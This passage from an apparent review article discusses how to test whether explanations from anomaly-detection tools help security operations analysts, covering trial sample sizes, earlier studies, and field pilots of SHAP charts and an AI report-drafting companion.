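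The analyst in their experiments was a model trained on labelled examples, so it had already learned what anomalies look like, unlike a person meeting a new kind of attack. The researchers also note that their method may not help anyone clear a normal event more quickly. This is a serious limitation for a SOC, where clearing harmless alerts is most of the work.

No controlled trial seems to have tested whether explanations based on PCA or LOF improve people's decisions. Most of the work described earlier relied on simulated analysts or on anomalies the researchers created. A SOC that displays a reconstruction error or a list of LOF neighbours next to an alert has good statistical reasons to think the information is relevant, but no measurements of how analysts use it.

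### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose analysts judge 70% of alerts correctly without explanations, and a researcher wants to know whether explanations raise this to 80%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at a significance level of 0.05. With p₁ and p₂ for the two accuracies, the number of decisions needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

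which gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to five points would roughly quadruple the number.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, which is rarely true when one person makes many of them. Some analysts escalate far more than others, as the Indonesian telecommunications study showed. If different analysts work in each condition, the researcher has to multiply n by

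1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of decisions per analyst and r is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With 20 decisions each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The trial then needs about 840 decisions, or 42 analysts, in each condition, which is far more people than a typical SOC employs.

Having the same analysts work in both conditions removes much of this penalty, because a cautious analyst is cautious in both. It doesn't make up for having too few alerts. If 1,000 people judged ContextBuddy's two false alarms, the researchers would know very precisely how people respond to those two alerts, but almost nothing about how they respond to other alerts.

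| Study | Who decided | Decisions per condition | Decisions on the tool's known errors, per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts | 1,300 to 1,475 | 104 to 118 |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | 96 | Not reported |
| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, 12 new to intrusion detection | 52 | 26 |

With 52 independent decisions per condition, a trial could reliably detect a rise from 70% accuracy only if accuracy reached about 91%. With 96 decisions, accuracy would have to reach about 86%. Small trials can find real effects, but those with significant results tend to overstate them, because only a large observed difference reaches significance. The 21-point gain with ContextBuddy may well be smaller in a larger trial.

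Real attacks are the hardest cases to collect. On the earlier network, where 8.7% of alerts are real, a trial with a realistic queue would need over 3,300 decisions per condition to include 290 on real alerts. At five minutes each, that is about 280 hours of analysts' time for one condition. Researchers shorten trials by putting a higher proportion of attacks in the queue. Half of the alerts in the ContextBuddy experiment were attacks, as were a fifth of the emails in Bono's. However, participants who see an attack every few minutes may be more alert than analysts who have already closed 50 false alarms that day.

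### Explanations that analysts did not open

Participants in laboratory experiments read explanations because they are put in front of them, but analysts at work may not. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot in live work. The team, from Sandia National Laboratories, added SHAP charts to a tool that 11 analysts were already using to triage suspicious files, such as PDFs. Red bars marked features that made a file look malicious, and green bars marked features that made it look harmless. The software recorded when analysts hovered over or clicked on the explanation and whether they escalated the alert, and the researchers compared periods before and after adding the charts.

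The analysts made little use of the charts, and their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers considered the deployment a failure for triage, although another group of security staff was interested in the tool. A before-and-after comparison with 11 people can't rule out a small benefit, and the task involved files rather than network traffic. The study is still valuable because the analysts were doing their normal jobs and nobody had asked them to look at the explanations.

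The researchers suggest practical reasons for the result. The analysts made most of their triage decisions in a central incident system that displayed the classifier's verdict but not the explanation, so they had to open another tool to see the SHAP chart. They may also not have questioned the verdict often enough to want a reason for it. In an earlier experiment by the team with a broader group of people, participants often agreed with the model whatever the explanation showed, and the number of features displayed made no significant difference.

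Low use also makes any benefit hard to detect. If reading an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, but analysts opened it for only one alert in five, overall accuracy would rise to 72%. By the formula above, a trial would need about 8,000 decisions in each condition to detect this two-point gain.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a more promising way to get analysts to use a tool. Two researchers worked in a SOC and built an AI companion that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the final decision. They first used it in their own triage work, then offered it to experienced analysts, who could choose whether to use it, for the final four months of the study.

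Voluntary use is a good sign that a tool saves effort, but a poor test of whether it improves decisions. If analysts use the companion mainly for routine alerts, their decisions on those alerts will look quick and accurate whether or not it helped. A SOC could avoid this problem by having software randomly choose which alerts come with a draft report, then checking a sample of decisions from both groups, including alerts that analysts closed.
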